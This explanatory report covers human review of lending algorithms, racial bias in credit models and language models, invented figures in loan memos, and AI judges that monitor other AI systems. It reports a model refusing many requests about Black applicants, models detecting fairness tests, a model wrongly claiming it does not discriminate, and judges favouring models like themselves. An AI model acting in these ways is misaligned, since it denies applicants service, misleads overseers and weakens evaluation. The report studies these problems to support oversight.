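The frequent objector catches more than twice as many of the algorithm's errors but makes the results much worse. Because the algorithm is 90% accurate, a reviewer has to overrule wrong decisions at nine times the rate of right ones to break even. If the algorithm were 99% accurate, that ratio would have to be 99 to one.

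The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, but in lending they rarely are. If a default costs the bank ten times what it earns on a good loan, overruling approvals is worthwhile whenever more than one in 11 of those borrowers would have defaulted, while overruling rejections is worthwhile only if more than ten in 11 would have repaid. Reducing wrongful rejections without adding many defaults, as Lu reports, therefore takes good judgement.

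A better algorithm can also make its reviewer less careful. In Dell'Acqua's formal model, set out in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. Beyond some point, the person and the algorithm together could do worse with a very good algorithm than with a mediocre one, because the person has stopped paying attention.

People may also find a middle course that is no better. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. The participants tended to average the two views with a fixed weight *w*:

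final prediction = *w* × algorithm's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction

People who always give the algorithm the same weight rely too little on their own knowledge when they know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't, and too much when they don't. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them decide when to depart from it, and reduced the error by 25%. In another experiment, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of something they alone knew reduced the error by 34%.

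This task was demand forecasting, not lending, but giving a machine's recommendations a fixed weight would also produce the pattern that the Joint Research Centre found. Its participants appear to have given the recommendations the same small weight, whichever machine made them.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments set different tasks. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made only 12 choices between two applicants, and had to pick one even if both looked unsuitable. The loan evaluators in the other experiment judged applications for credit. The two studies also defined success differently, which affected the overseers' incentives. For the loan evaluators, correcting the algorithm's mistakes was part of judging applications well. The Joint Research Centre's participants had two separate aims, choosing strong performers and avoiding discrimination, but earned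 money only for choosing strong performers.

Incentives can't explain everything, because the Centre's participants did not improve at the paid task either, and did worse than if they had simply followed the machine. A better explanation for that part of the result is that they had no facts the generic model lacked, so there was little they could correct. When they overruled it, they were mostly replacing a model fitted to 528 people's behaviour with their own general impressions.

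Whether people catch an algorithm's errors also depends on the kind of error. The loan evaluators caught cases in which the algorithm's reasons clashed. But the generic model consistently marked men up and women down, and a user who checked the grades would have found that they supported the recommendation. Training reviewers to look for contradictions would therefore do little about amplified bias. Detecting that bias requires comparing outcomes across many decisions, which a reviewer who sees one application at a time cannot do.

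Data from working lenders support the importance of information. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company whose loan officers decide on small business loans after receiving an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond what the model's recommendations achieved when they collected and used more soft information, which is knowledge that does not fit easily into a data field, such as an impression of how well the owner understands the business. They added less when they had conflicts of interest, distrusted algorithms or were mentally tired. Judging officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable.

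*Second Opinions* analyses LendingClub, an American lending platform that selects some borrowers at random for verification, which allows a person to review the algorithm's decision. Because selection is random, the paper can compare borrowers with identical visible credit profiles who differ only in whether a person reviewed them. Human review led to significantly higher interest rates. The increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's predictions. The paper attributes this to reviewers finding hidden risks rather than to higher rates pushing borrowers into default.

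### What reviewers at German lenders can see and change

Few loan officers work in conditions as controlled as those in an experiment. *Crediting Humans* (2025), by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, mostly at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, examines consumer lending in Germany for loans of up to about €1 million. After a roundtable with 13 experts, the researchers interviewed 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and staff of the financial regulator and of Schufa, the main German credit reference agency.

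A bank's system combines a loan applicant's data with an outside credit score and displays a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, so they pass the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

The yellow light is a sensible way to use an expert's time, and Züger and colleagues recommend the idea for other fields. But an analyst sees a wrong red light only if the adviser notices a problem.

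Advisers sometimes notice what the system misses because they talk to the customer. One described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension started, but the system would have treated him as having no income. Another banker recalled a home loan that staff processed by hand because the applicants were parents on parental leave and their situation did not fit the form. In both examples, the adviser had private information that the system had no field for. Such information would have justified an override in the demand forecasting experiments, and the Joint Research Centre's participants lacked it.

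The same freedom allows errors that the system would not make. A business adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department would turn down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in that industry. At one conference, a bank's representative said that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan if everything looked good but the employee had a bad gut feeling. An override like that may reflect something the employee noticed about the applicant, or it may be prejudice, and the bank can't tell which unless it asks for a reason.

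Reviewers can correct the data and, in some cases, bypass the system. It is harder for them to influence the rules behind the traffic light, which management sets and IT staff build in, or the outside score, which comes from a separate organisation. If a rule is wrong for every parent on leave, an alert adviser can help only one family at a time, and whether the others get help depends on which branch they visit. People who apply online may have no adviser and no free text field in which to explain their circumstances.

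Many reviewers also understand the system poorly. Managers told the researchers that the systems followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but some employees who worked with them every day called them AI. Even some experts directly involved in lending considerably overestimated what the systems could do. Reviewers who don't know which facts the system has used cannot tell whether their own knowledge adds to those facts, and overestimating the system's abilities is likely to encourage automation bias.

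An employer can push staff in either direction. Züger and colleagues suggest that officers will be more cautious if their bonuses depend on accurate forecasts rather than on the amount lent. Employees who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may also be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Their fear is reasonable, because the bank will probably never find out that an officer who followed a red light turned away a good borrower, but it will have a record of who overruled the light if a borrower defaults.

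The study relies on bank employees' accounts of their own work, and they have an interest in describing their judgement as indispensable. It did not measure how often staff overrule the traffic light or how often they are right to do so. It is still useful because it shows that a real reviewer may have more information than the Joint Research Centre's participants did, and more reasons not to disclose it.

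### How the experiments compare with other research

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on decision tasks and better on content creation. It was more likely to outperform both when the people alone were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

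The Joint Research Centre's experiment fits this pattern. Its result is, if anything, slightly worse than the average, because its participants did not even improve on people working alone. *The Power of Disagreement* is an exception, because it found a gain where the meta-analysis would predict a loss: the algorithm was already highly accurate and the task was a decision. This does not contradict the average, since the gain appeared only when evaluators limited themselves to a small number of well-chosen corrections. A bank that has a person oversee an accurate model without guidance should expect the average result.

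The meta-analysis covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, before language models were common in banks. Neither lending experiment used a language model; the algorithms in both produced scores or recommendations from a fixed set of data. Someone reviewing a credit memo written by a language model has to check prose, where contradictions may be easier to spot, or smooth writing may hide them.

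The editors' introduction to the special issue gives a more recent overview, although it summarises 39 papers without pooling their results. Submissions for the issue closed in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched, so it too contains little about language models. Several of its papers support using human judgement selectively. In a field experiment at an American chain of car parts shops, letting people adjust the forecasts that went into a stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most with high-margin products and with those that had little sales history, where the algorithm had less data.

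In another paper in the issue, *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a banker together. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, contrary to what critics of human overrides might have feared. Customers were also more willing to follow advice when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, because they trusted it more and not because they thought the banker had improved it.

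## Bias and confabulation when machines assess credit and documents

Both lending experiments measured how people responded to the algorithm's mistakes, without examining what caused them. A lender designing a check also needs to know the causes, because a credit model that undervalues one group of applicants requires a different check from a language model that puts an invented profit figure into a loan memo.

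### How a credit model acquires bias

A credit model learns to predict the known outcome, or label, of each past case. If the label is the loan officer's decision, the model learns to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. Repayment is a better label, but a lender has it only for the applicants its officers approved. If those officers approved women only when their applications were exceptionally strong, the women in the data will have repaid unusually well, and the model may overrate women who apply later, which is the opposite of the officers' bias.

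A credit model can still be biased when race and sex are left out, because other variables can stand in for them. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries much of the information that a race field would. If loan officers refused people because of their race, a model trained on their decisions can reproduce those refusals from postcodes alone.

Some gaps between groups reflect real differences in finances. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), on American mortgages, distinguishes between disparities that a model learns from biased past decisions and disparities that come from its predictive variables. A developer can try to correct the model if lenders used to refuse Black applicants whose finances matched those of approved white applicants. But if Black applicants have smaller down payments on average, even a model without that bias will refuse more of them, and closing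 the gap may require policies outside the lender's control.

Estimates vary on how much applicants' finances explain racial and ethnic gaps in mortgage refusals. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), which covers applications from 2018 and 2019, statistical controls removed about half of the gaps. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data and found that observable risk explained most of the gap. Government underwriting software that does not receive applicants' race also approved minority applicants less often. The unexplained remainder is not a reliable measure of discrimination, because Bhutta and colleagues found signs that their data omitted other risk factors.

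People who have borrowed little have what lenders call a **thin credit file**, which gives a model less to go on. A sensible model then relies more on the average for similar people:

estimated risk = *w* × risk suggested by own record + (1 − *w*) × average risk of similar applicants

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 5%. Two applicants each have a clean record that suggests a risk of 2%, but 10% of people like them default. The model averages these two figures, giving more weight to the applicant's own record when it is longer. A long record might get a weight of 0.9, which gives an estimate of 2.8% and a loan, while a thin file might get 0.3, which gives 7.6% and a refusal. Young people and recent immigrants often have thin files, so a model can wrongly refuse more of them even if its labels contain no prejudice. Retraining on the same data won't help.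 The lender needs more information about these applicants, such as their rent payments.

A biased model affects more applicants than one prejudiced loan officer does, because it makes the same error in every branch. It also removes the second chance applicants had when officers differed. Suppose each officer wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants and officers' mistakes are unrelated. A creditworthy applicant who tries three branches then has a 0.8% chance of being refused at all three. If the branches all use one model with the same error rate, the chance is 20%.

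### When training enlarges a bias

A model that refuses women as often as past loan officers did has copied their bias. Training can also enlarge a bias, as Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people viewed sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

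To find out why, they retrained the model on labels they controlled. The table gives each bias in percentage points above an even split.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

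The model copied the bias when the labels were otherwise correct and enlarged it when they were noisy. Random labels have no connection with the faces, so the model can learn only that "more sad" is slightly more common. Answering "more sad" every time matches 53% of those labels, while answering it at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²). The most accurate strategy therefore increases the bias from 3 percentage points above an even split to 50.

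Loan officers' decisions are noisy too. Officers in the restructuring department approved fewer requests around midday, and those at the Chinese bank treated low-status applicants more harshly on busy days. A model trained on such decisions could amplify a slight bias in them. But the amplification depends on the model having to answer yes or no, and many credit models produce a probability instead. A model that gave every set of faces a 53% chance of being sad would have the same bias as its labels, but if someone set the cut-off at 50%, it would classify every set as sad.

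Glickman and Sharot then tested whether the model's bias spreads back to people. Another 50 participants judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the model's drifted from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the model's showed no such drift. Those who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person drifted less, to 55%, so both the model's answers and the AI label contributed.

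People's own estimates also became more accurate after they worked with an accurate algorithm in a task about moving dots. A biased algorithm influenced people just as strongly, but they underestimated its effect. In another test, 85% of the pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced of a "financial manager" showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to choose a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager.

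Glancing at faces is very different from reading a loan file. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment barely followed their systems, although they made only 12 choices each, which left little time for drift. Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once and did not retrain the model on the drifted answers. A bank could accidentally retrain its model on drifted answers if it trains each new version on its reviewers' decisions. The reviewers' growing agreement with the model would then look like evidence that the model was right.

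### Mortgage applications that differed only in race

A language model learns from general text, so a lender cannot trace its bias to the lender's own past decisions. It can still test for one by changing an applicant's race and nothing else. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, did this in April 2024 with 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. They then estimated

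recommendation = *a* × credit score + *b* × Black + a constant for each loan

The constant absorbs everything that the six versions share, so *b* measures only the effect of the word "Black" in place of "White".

The model recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. Its recommended interest rates for Black applicants were 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest gap was 0.47 percentage points, which would cost a borrower with an average loan about $35,700 over 30 years.

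Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, tested at about the same time, also recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more across models. Meta's Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so they showed almost no racial gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, and its responses often included objections to the mention of race. In an automated process, even well-meant refusals could leave Black applicants waiting longer.

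When the researchers replaced race with names that most Americans associate with one race, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest. Interest rates rose by 0.06 points when they replaced the city with the smallest share of Black residents in a state with the one with the largest share. These versions are closer to real use, because a lender is unlikely to type an applicant's race into a prompt, but a chatbot may well receive a name and address.

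Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points, even though it did not tell the model to ignore race. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. The "no bias" instruction also lowered the rates recommended for white applicants by about 0.11 points, so a bank that added it would change its pricing for everyone.

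To see whether the higher rates might reflect real risk, the researchers also tested the model on 1,000 actual loans with the borrowers' true credit scores (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026, slides also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*). After allowing for credit score and debts, the model's rates were 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers when the prompt included race. When it did not, they were 0.06 points higher, which could be chance. Black borrowers fell behind on payments 1.1 points more often than white borrowers, but the margin of error was about eight points either way. The data therefore do not support the higher rates, but they are too imprecise to show that the two groups carried equal risk.

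### Tests of newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on lending, hiring and medical triage. They put 40 names that signal race and gender on otherwise identical profiles and asked the models to rate each applicant, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 differences between racial groups was statistically significant.

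That is reassuring, but the test could have missed small effects, and it was less sensitive in lending than in hiring. When the models rated loan applicants individually, the researchers could rule out gaps as large as those earlier work had found in decisions about charitable aid. They could not rule out such gaps when the models ranked applicants side by side. Ranking also introduced an unrelated error, a slight advantage for applicants listed first. This advantage was about twice the size of the largest racial difference in rankings, although the data were not enough to confirm that it was larger.

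The models also detected when they were being tested. When four applications differed only in the name, the models tied them every time. In response to a later open-ended question about the purpose of the request, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models are racially biased. The researchers therefore mixed stronger and weaker applications to make the comparison less obvious.

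*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such tests find bias that isn't there. An earlier draft reported substantial bias because the spread in scores across six racial and gender groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same request. Chance alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average that much larger than the gap between two. In 7,909 decisions by four models, the corrected test found a consistent group effect only in hiring, where white men's names received slightly lower scores than the others.

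An average can also hide bias. If a model charges half of Black applicants 0.5 percentage points more than otherwise identical white applicants and the other half 0.5 points less, the average gap is zero even though race changed every rate. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which states the applicant's race in the prompt, therefore also counts how often race changes the recommended rate in either direction.

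*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released over three years and found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations. The gaps from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models. But a lender cannot assume these gaps have disappeared, because the 2026 lending tests signalled race only through names, and even in 2024 names produced much smaller gaps than stated race.

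Fair decisions may also be less robust than they look. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England economists writing in a personal capacity, examined the internal workings of a small open model from Google as it assessed mortgage applications. Their preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, reports no racial gap in the model's decisions on 1,500 pairs of applications. But the numbers representing each application inside the model differed with the race that the name suggested, and the difference grew through most of the model's layers. When the researchers multiplied the average difference and added it back at a middle layer, many decisions changed.

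They multiplied it by between 5 and 40, far beyond anything in ordinary use, so the experiment shows only that the information could affect decisions. More practically, adjusting fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of parameters was enough to make its decisions biased, so a lender that adapts a model to its own work should repeat the fairness test afterwards.

### Pandemic loans and the process that automation replaced

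These tests compare a machine with a perfectly even-handed lender. The Paycheck Protection Program lets researchers compare machines with actual lenders. This American scheme of about $806 billion helped businesses keep their staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, so private lenders took almost no risk, but they decided which firms to serve.

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with strong racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. The pattern across lenders could partly reflect where Black owners chose to apply, so the change within banks is useful evidence, although banks that automated may have changed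 other things at the same time.

*Automation Can Mitigate Racial Disparities in Small Business Lending*, an earlier set of slides by Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), gives three reasons for the effect. Automation lowers the cost of handling each loan, which makes small loans worthwhile. It lets lenders serve places where they have no branch. It also takes the decision away from people who may discriminate.

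The cost of processing applications can contribute to a racial gap in lending without any prejudice. Suppose a lender earns a 5% fee on each loan and spends $1,000 on each application. It loses money on any loan below $20,000, so it turns small firms away. If automation cuts the cost to $100, the threshold falls to $2,000. Where Black-owned firms tend to be smaller, this alone narrows the racial gap.

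Prejudice probably played a part too. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021) reports that Black-owned businesses were least likely to get their loans from small and mid-sized banks, which left the most to personal judgement. The lenders bore almost no credit risk, so fear of default can't explain much of the disparity. The old process let staff decide whom to help first and whose paperwork was worth the trouble, and banks may not have recorded those decisions as refusals.

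This evidence doesn't clear credit models of bias. The software mostly automated the handling of applications, and lenders didn't need to predict who would repay, so the usual way that past lending decisions bias predictions was largely absent. Howell and colleagues say that complex algorithms might lead to more discrimination based on statistical patterns. For ordinary mortgages, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost. A bank that checked only its approvals would miss the larger gaps in cost.

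### Figures that appear in no document

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If a loan memo has reached the words "operating profit rose to", the most likely continuation is a number. This is true even if the model hasn't been given the figure, perhaps because the company never reported it or the search tool fetched the wrong page. The model may then produce a figure typical of such a company, and the sentence will read as well as a true one. It will write "not stated" only if training or instructions have made that more likely than a number.

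Some wrong figures come from misreading a real document rather than from confabulation. Examples in Lonkar's (2026) theoretical framework, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, include reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, dropping a minus sign and moving a payment from the debit column to the credit column. The common measure of document recognition software, the share of characters it gets wrong, gives these errors the same weight as a misspelt street name. One wrong character on a page of 2,000 characters gives an error rate of 0.05%, even if it turns a loss into a profit.

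Simple arithmetic can catch some misreadings. In one of Lonkar's fictional bank statements, a payroll payment of 480,000 reduces the balance from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250. If the software drops the minus sign, it calculates a balance of 3,090,250, which doesn't match the one on the statement. Arithmetic is a weaker defence against confabulation, because a model that invents both the costs and the profit can produce figures that add up. Lonkar therefore wants software to report the arithmetic check separately from the evidence for each figure.

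Fluent writing makes such errors harder to spot because reviewers rely on cues in how a passage is written. A junior analyst who doesn't understand the accounts tends to leave gaps, write vaguely or add a question mark, and a supervisor learns to check those passages more closely. A language model can write a supported figure and an invented one in the same confident prose, so these cues no longer show the supervisor where to look. A model's statements about itself can be just as confident and wrong. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals", but their experiment found that they did.

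Current models also draw conclusions that a document doesn't support. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, added deposits to bank statements, each described only as an electronic credit from a named person or company, and asked which could be of foreign origin. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude labelled deposits with Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names as foreign in all 120 cases. A name is very weak evidence of where money came from, and in a real application such a label could mean extra questions for the borrower. The wording of the question invited suspicion, so the models might apply this label less often unprompted. The paper's own agent framework reduced Gemini's average bias in one version of the test from 88% to 60%.

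No such figure carries over from one task to another. The rate of invented figures depends on the model, the documents, the search tool and the question. FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings from 2023, is a common starting point, but its original results describe models that developers have long since replaced. A lender has to measure the rate on its own documents, and a clean result is weaker than it sounds. If staff check *n* figures and find no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is

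1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Even if a check of 300 figures finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a memo with 40 figures has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. The rate could be even higher if the 300 figures come from a few similar documents, because their errors may be correlated.

To make checking practical, Lonkar suggests giving the reviewer each figure with the original wording, its location on the page and the results of any automatic checks. Comparing two numbers side by side takes seconds, whereas finding one in a 200-page report can take much longer. A figure with no source then stands out because its source box is empty, as long as software finds the passage in the document and the language model doesn't write the quotation.

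### How machine errors differ from human ones

People, credit models and language models differ in how often they make mistakes, how consistent and easy to detect those mistakes are, and how far the mistakes spread before anyone discovers them.

| | People | Credit models | Language models reading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Varies with the officer, hour and workload | Often lower than people's on routine cases | Varies with the model and task, and adds up across many figures |
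| **Consistency** | Low, as the same file can get different answers | High, as the same data get the same score | Mixed, as wording or a repeat run can change the answer |
| **Detectability** | Slips often leave visible signs, but prejudice is hard to prove | Bias is invisible in one file but measurable across many | Invented figures look normal until someone opens the source |
| **Reach before discovery** | One officer's cases | Every case the model has scored | Every document since the last change of model or instructions |

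In one month, the algorithm in the restructuring department from the fatigue study settled 64,950 requests, while the average officer decided 883. The bank would need about 74 officers to match that volume. If the algorithm and the officers were all wrong 5% of the time, the algorithm would make about 3,250 mistakes, and so would the officers together. The officers' mistakes would have many causes and affect many kinds of borrower, but the algorithm's could all come from one bad rule and fall on the same group. In that case, correcting the rule would stop all of the algorithm's mistakes at once, whereas retraining one officer would address only that officer's 44 or so.

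Consistency also makes a machine easier to test. Bowen and colleagues calculated that they needed 962 applications per group to reliably detect a 3.7-point difference in approvals. An officer who decides 46 requests a day would need about 42 working days to review two such groups, and the bank couldn't expect an honest result if it showed the officer the same file twice with a different race. It can run this comparison on a credit model in an afternoon, before the first customer applies. With language models, the bank also has to repeat each request to measure how much the answers vary by chance, and disguise the comparison well enough that the model doesn't detect a test.

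## AI systems that check other AI systems

AI systems need checking after launch even if they were tested beforehand, but an AI agent can do far more than people can review. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* summarises the Board's June draft. The Board accepts that firms may need a second agent to monitor the first, because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. One large bank whose agent writes fraud rules monitors more than 80 million signals a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each signal would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the bank would need almost 28,000 people to check them all.

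### A payment that passes through several checks

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay €18,400 to a furniture company.

1. The agent submits the payee, the account number, the amount and its reason: "invoice 2217, 46 office chairs delivered on 3 September". It has no power to release the money.
2. Fixed rules test the proposal. The payee must be on the approved list, the account number must match the one on file, the amount must be below the agent's limit of €25,000, and the firm must not have paid the invoice already. The payment passes all four.
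3. A second model fetches the purchase order and the delivery note from the firm's records and compares them with the stated reason. The firm ordered 46 chairs, but the delivery note lists only 40.
4. Because the records conflict, the system sends the case to an employee with the two documents side by side. The employee phones the warehouse and approves €16,000 for the 40 chairs.
5. The system logs the proposal, the result of each check and the final decision.

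The rules could not have caught this error, since they do not check delivery notes. For limits and duplicates, the second model adds little to the rules, because a simple comparison is cheaper and more reliable. The system also has to *fail closed*, meaning that a payment waits if any check is unavailable. If a missing answer counts as approval, payments go through without the second model's check whenever it crashes.

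Meta's Muse, a consumer agent launched in the United States in September 2026, has a similar structure. Republic World's *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps* reports that a separate agent monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it seek authorisation. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*, Muse asks the user before it completes a purchase but carries out "low-risk" tasks without approval. Sorting tasks by risk is therefore itself a check, because the user never sees an action that the system wrongly classes as low-risk.

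### Rules, anomaly detectors and language-model judges

**Fixed rules** fail when their coverage has gaps. They have no training data, so they can't share a language model's misconceptions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, therefore prefers fixed checks wherever they exist, but points out that they can't detect faults outside the class they were written for. TD Bank's rules for Zelle payments, for example, worked as written but could almost never trigger.

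**Statistical anomaly detectors** learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. They can catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as a cleaning company's invoice for three times the usual amount. But they measure how unusual a transaction is, not whether it is wrong. If the agent has paid the same tax twice every month for a year, the detector will treat the double payment as normal.

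**Language-model judges** read the content, as the second model in the example does. Their errors are the hardest to predict. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on financial uses of language models, lists their known biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers. It recommends comparing a judge's scores with human ratings of the same cases and having experts recheck the scores periodically.

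AI judges have had mixed results in tests on financial work. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a judge consistently gave AI-written financial models higher marks than human experts did. A detailed marking guide raised the correlation between its marks and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the marks were still too generous. The study also excluded one model from an analysis because that model, when used as a judge, was strongly biased towards its own work. *MBABench* (2026) had better results when it planted specific errors in correct finance spreadsheets, as the judge's decisions largely matched those of experts. In one case the judge detected that an agent had entered fixed numbers instead of formulas, so the spreadsheet would be wrong if the start date changed.

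*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on the same task, finding errors planted in financial documents, most of them Chinese. The hardest errors were contradictions, such as growth of 10.9% in a report's text but 5.7% in a table. The table below converts the results for such reasoning errors into counts per 100 planted errors.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Errors missed | False flags (approx.) |
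|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 43 | 144 |
| People | 44 | 56 | 8 |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of its flags were wrong, while people's were usually right. Newer models would probably score better. But the researchers used GPT-4o to write the errors and to filter them before experts made the final selection, so the test may have favored it.

### When two models make the same mistake

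A second model is most useful if it is right where the first is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions from another leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

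Suppose an agent gets 100 answers wrong, and a judge checks them against its own answers, 50 of which are also wrong. If the judge picked at random among three wrong options in those 50 cases, it would approve about 17 of the agent's errors. If it instead made the same mistake as the agent in 60% of them, it would approve 30. It would reject the other 20 only because it made a different mistake, so those rejections would be hits but not right-reason hits.

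Some overlap is unsurprising, since a well-written multiple-choice question has a wrong answer that tempts people too. More troubling, accurate models had more errors in common. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers, but the effect of accuracy remained after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. They also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This underrated models that were more accurate than the judge and overrated those that were less accurate, especially those from the judge's company, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as correct.

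Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges directly. Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The researchers also had each model's multiple-choice answers to the same questions, from which they calculated how alike each judge and answerer were:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

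Chance agreement is how much two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree, so a score of 0 means the models agree no more than that. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This is partly legitimate, because better models tend to resemble good judges and deserve higher scores. Allowing for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

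Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. They call the link between similarity and judges' scores a correlation because nobody has yet made a model less similar without also changing its ability. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from delivery notes.

### What a panel of judges adds

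A firm might respond by asking several models and taking a vote. If their errors are correlated, the panel contains less evidence than its size suggests. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, researchers often estimate

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With no correlation, ten judges count as ten. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

Three papers use this formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Their judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as well as older and smaller *open-weight*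 models, which anyone can download.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
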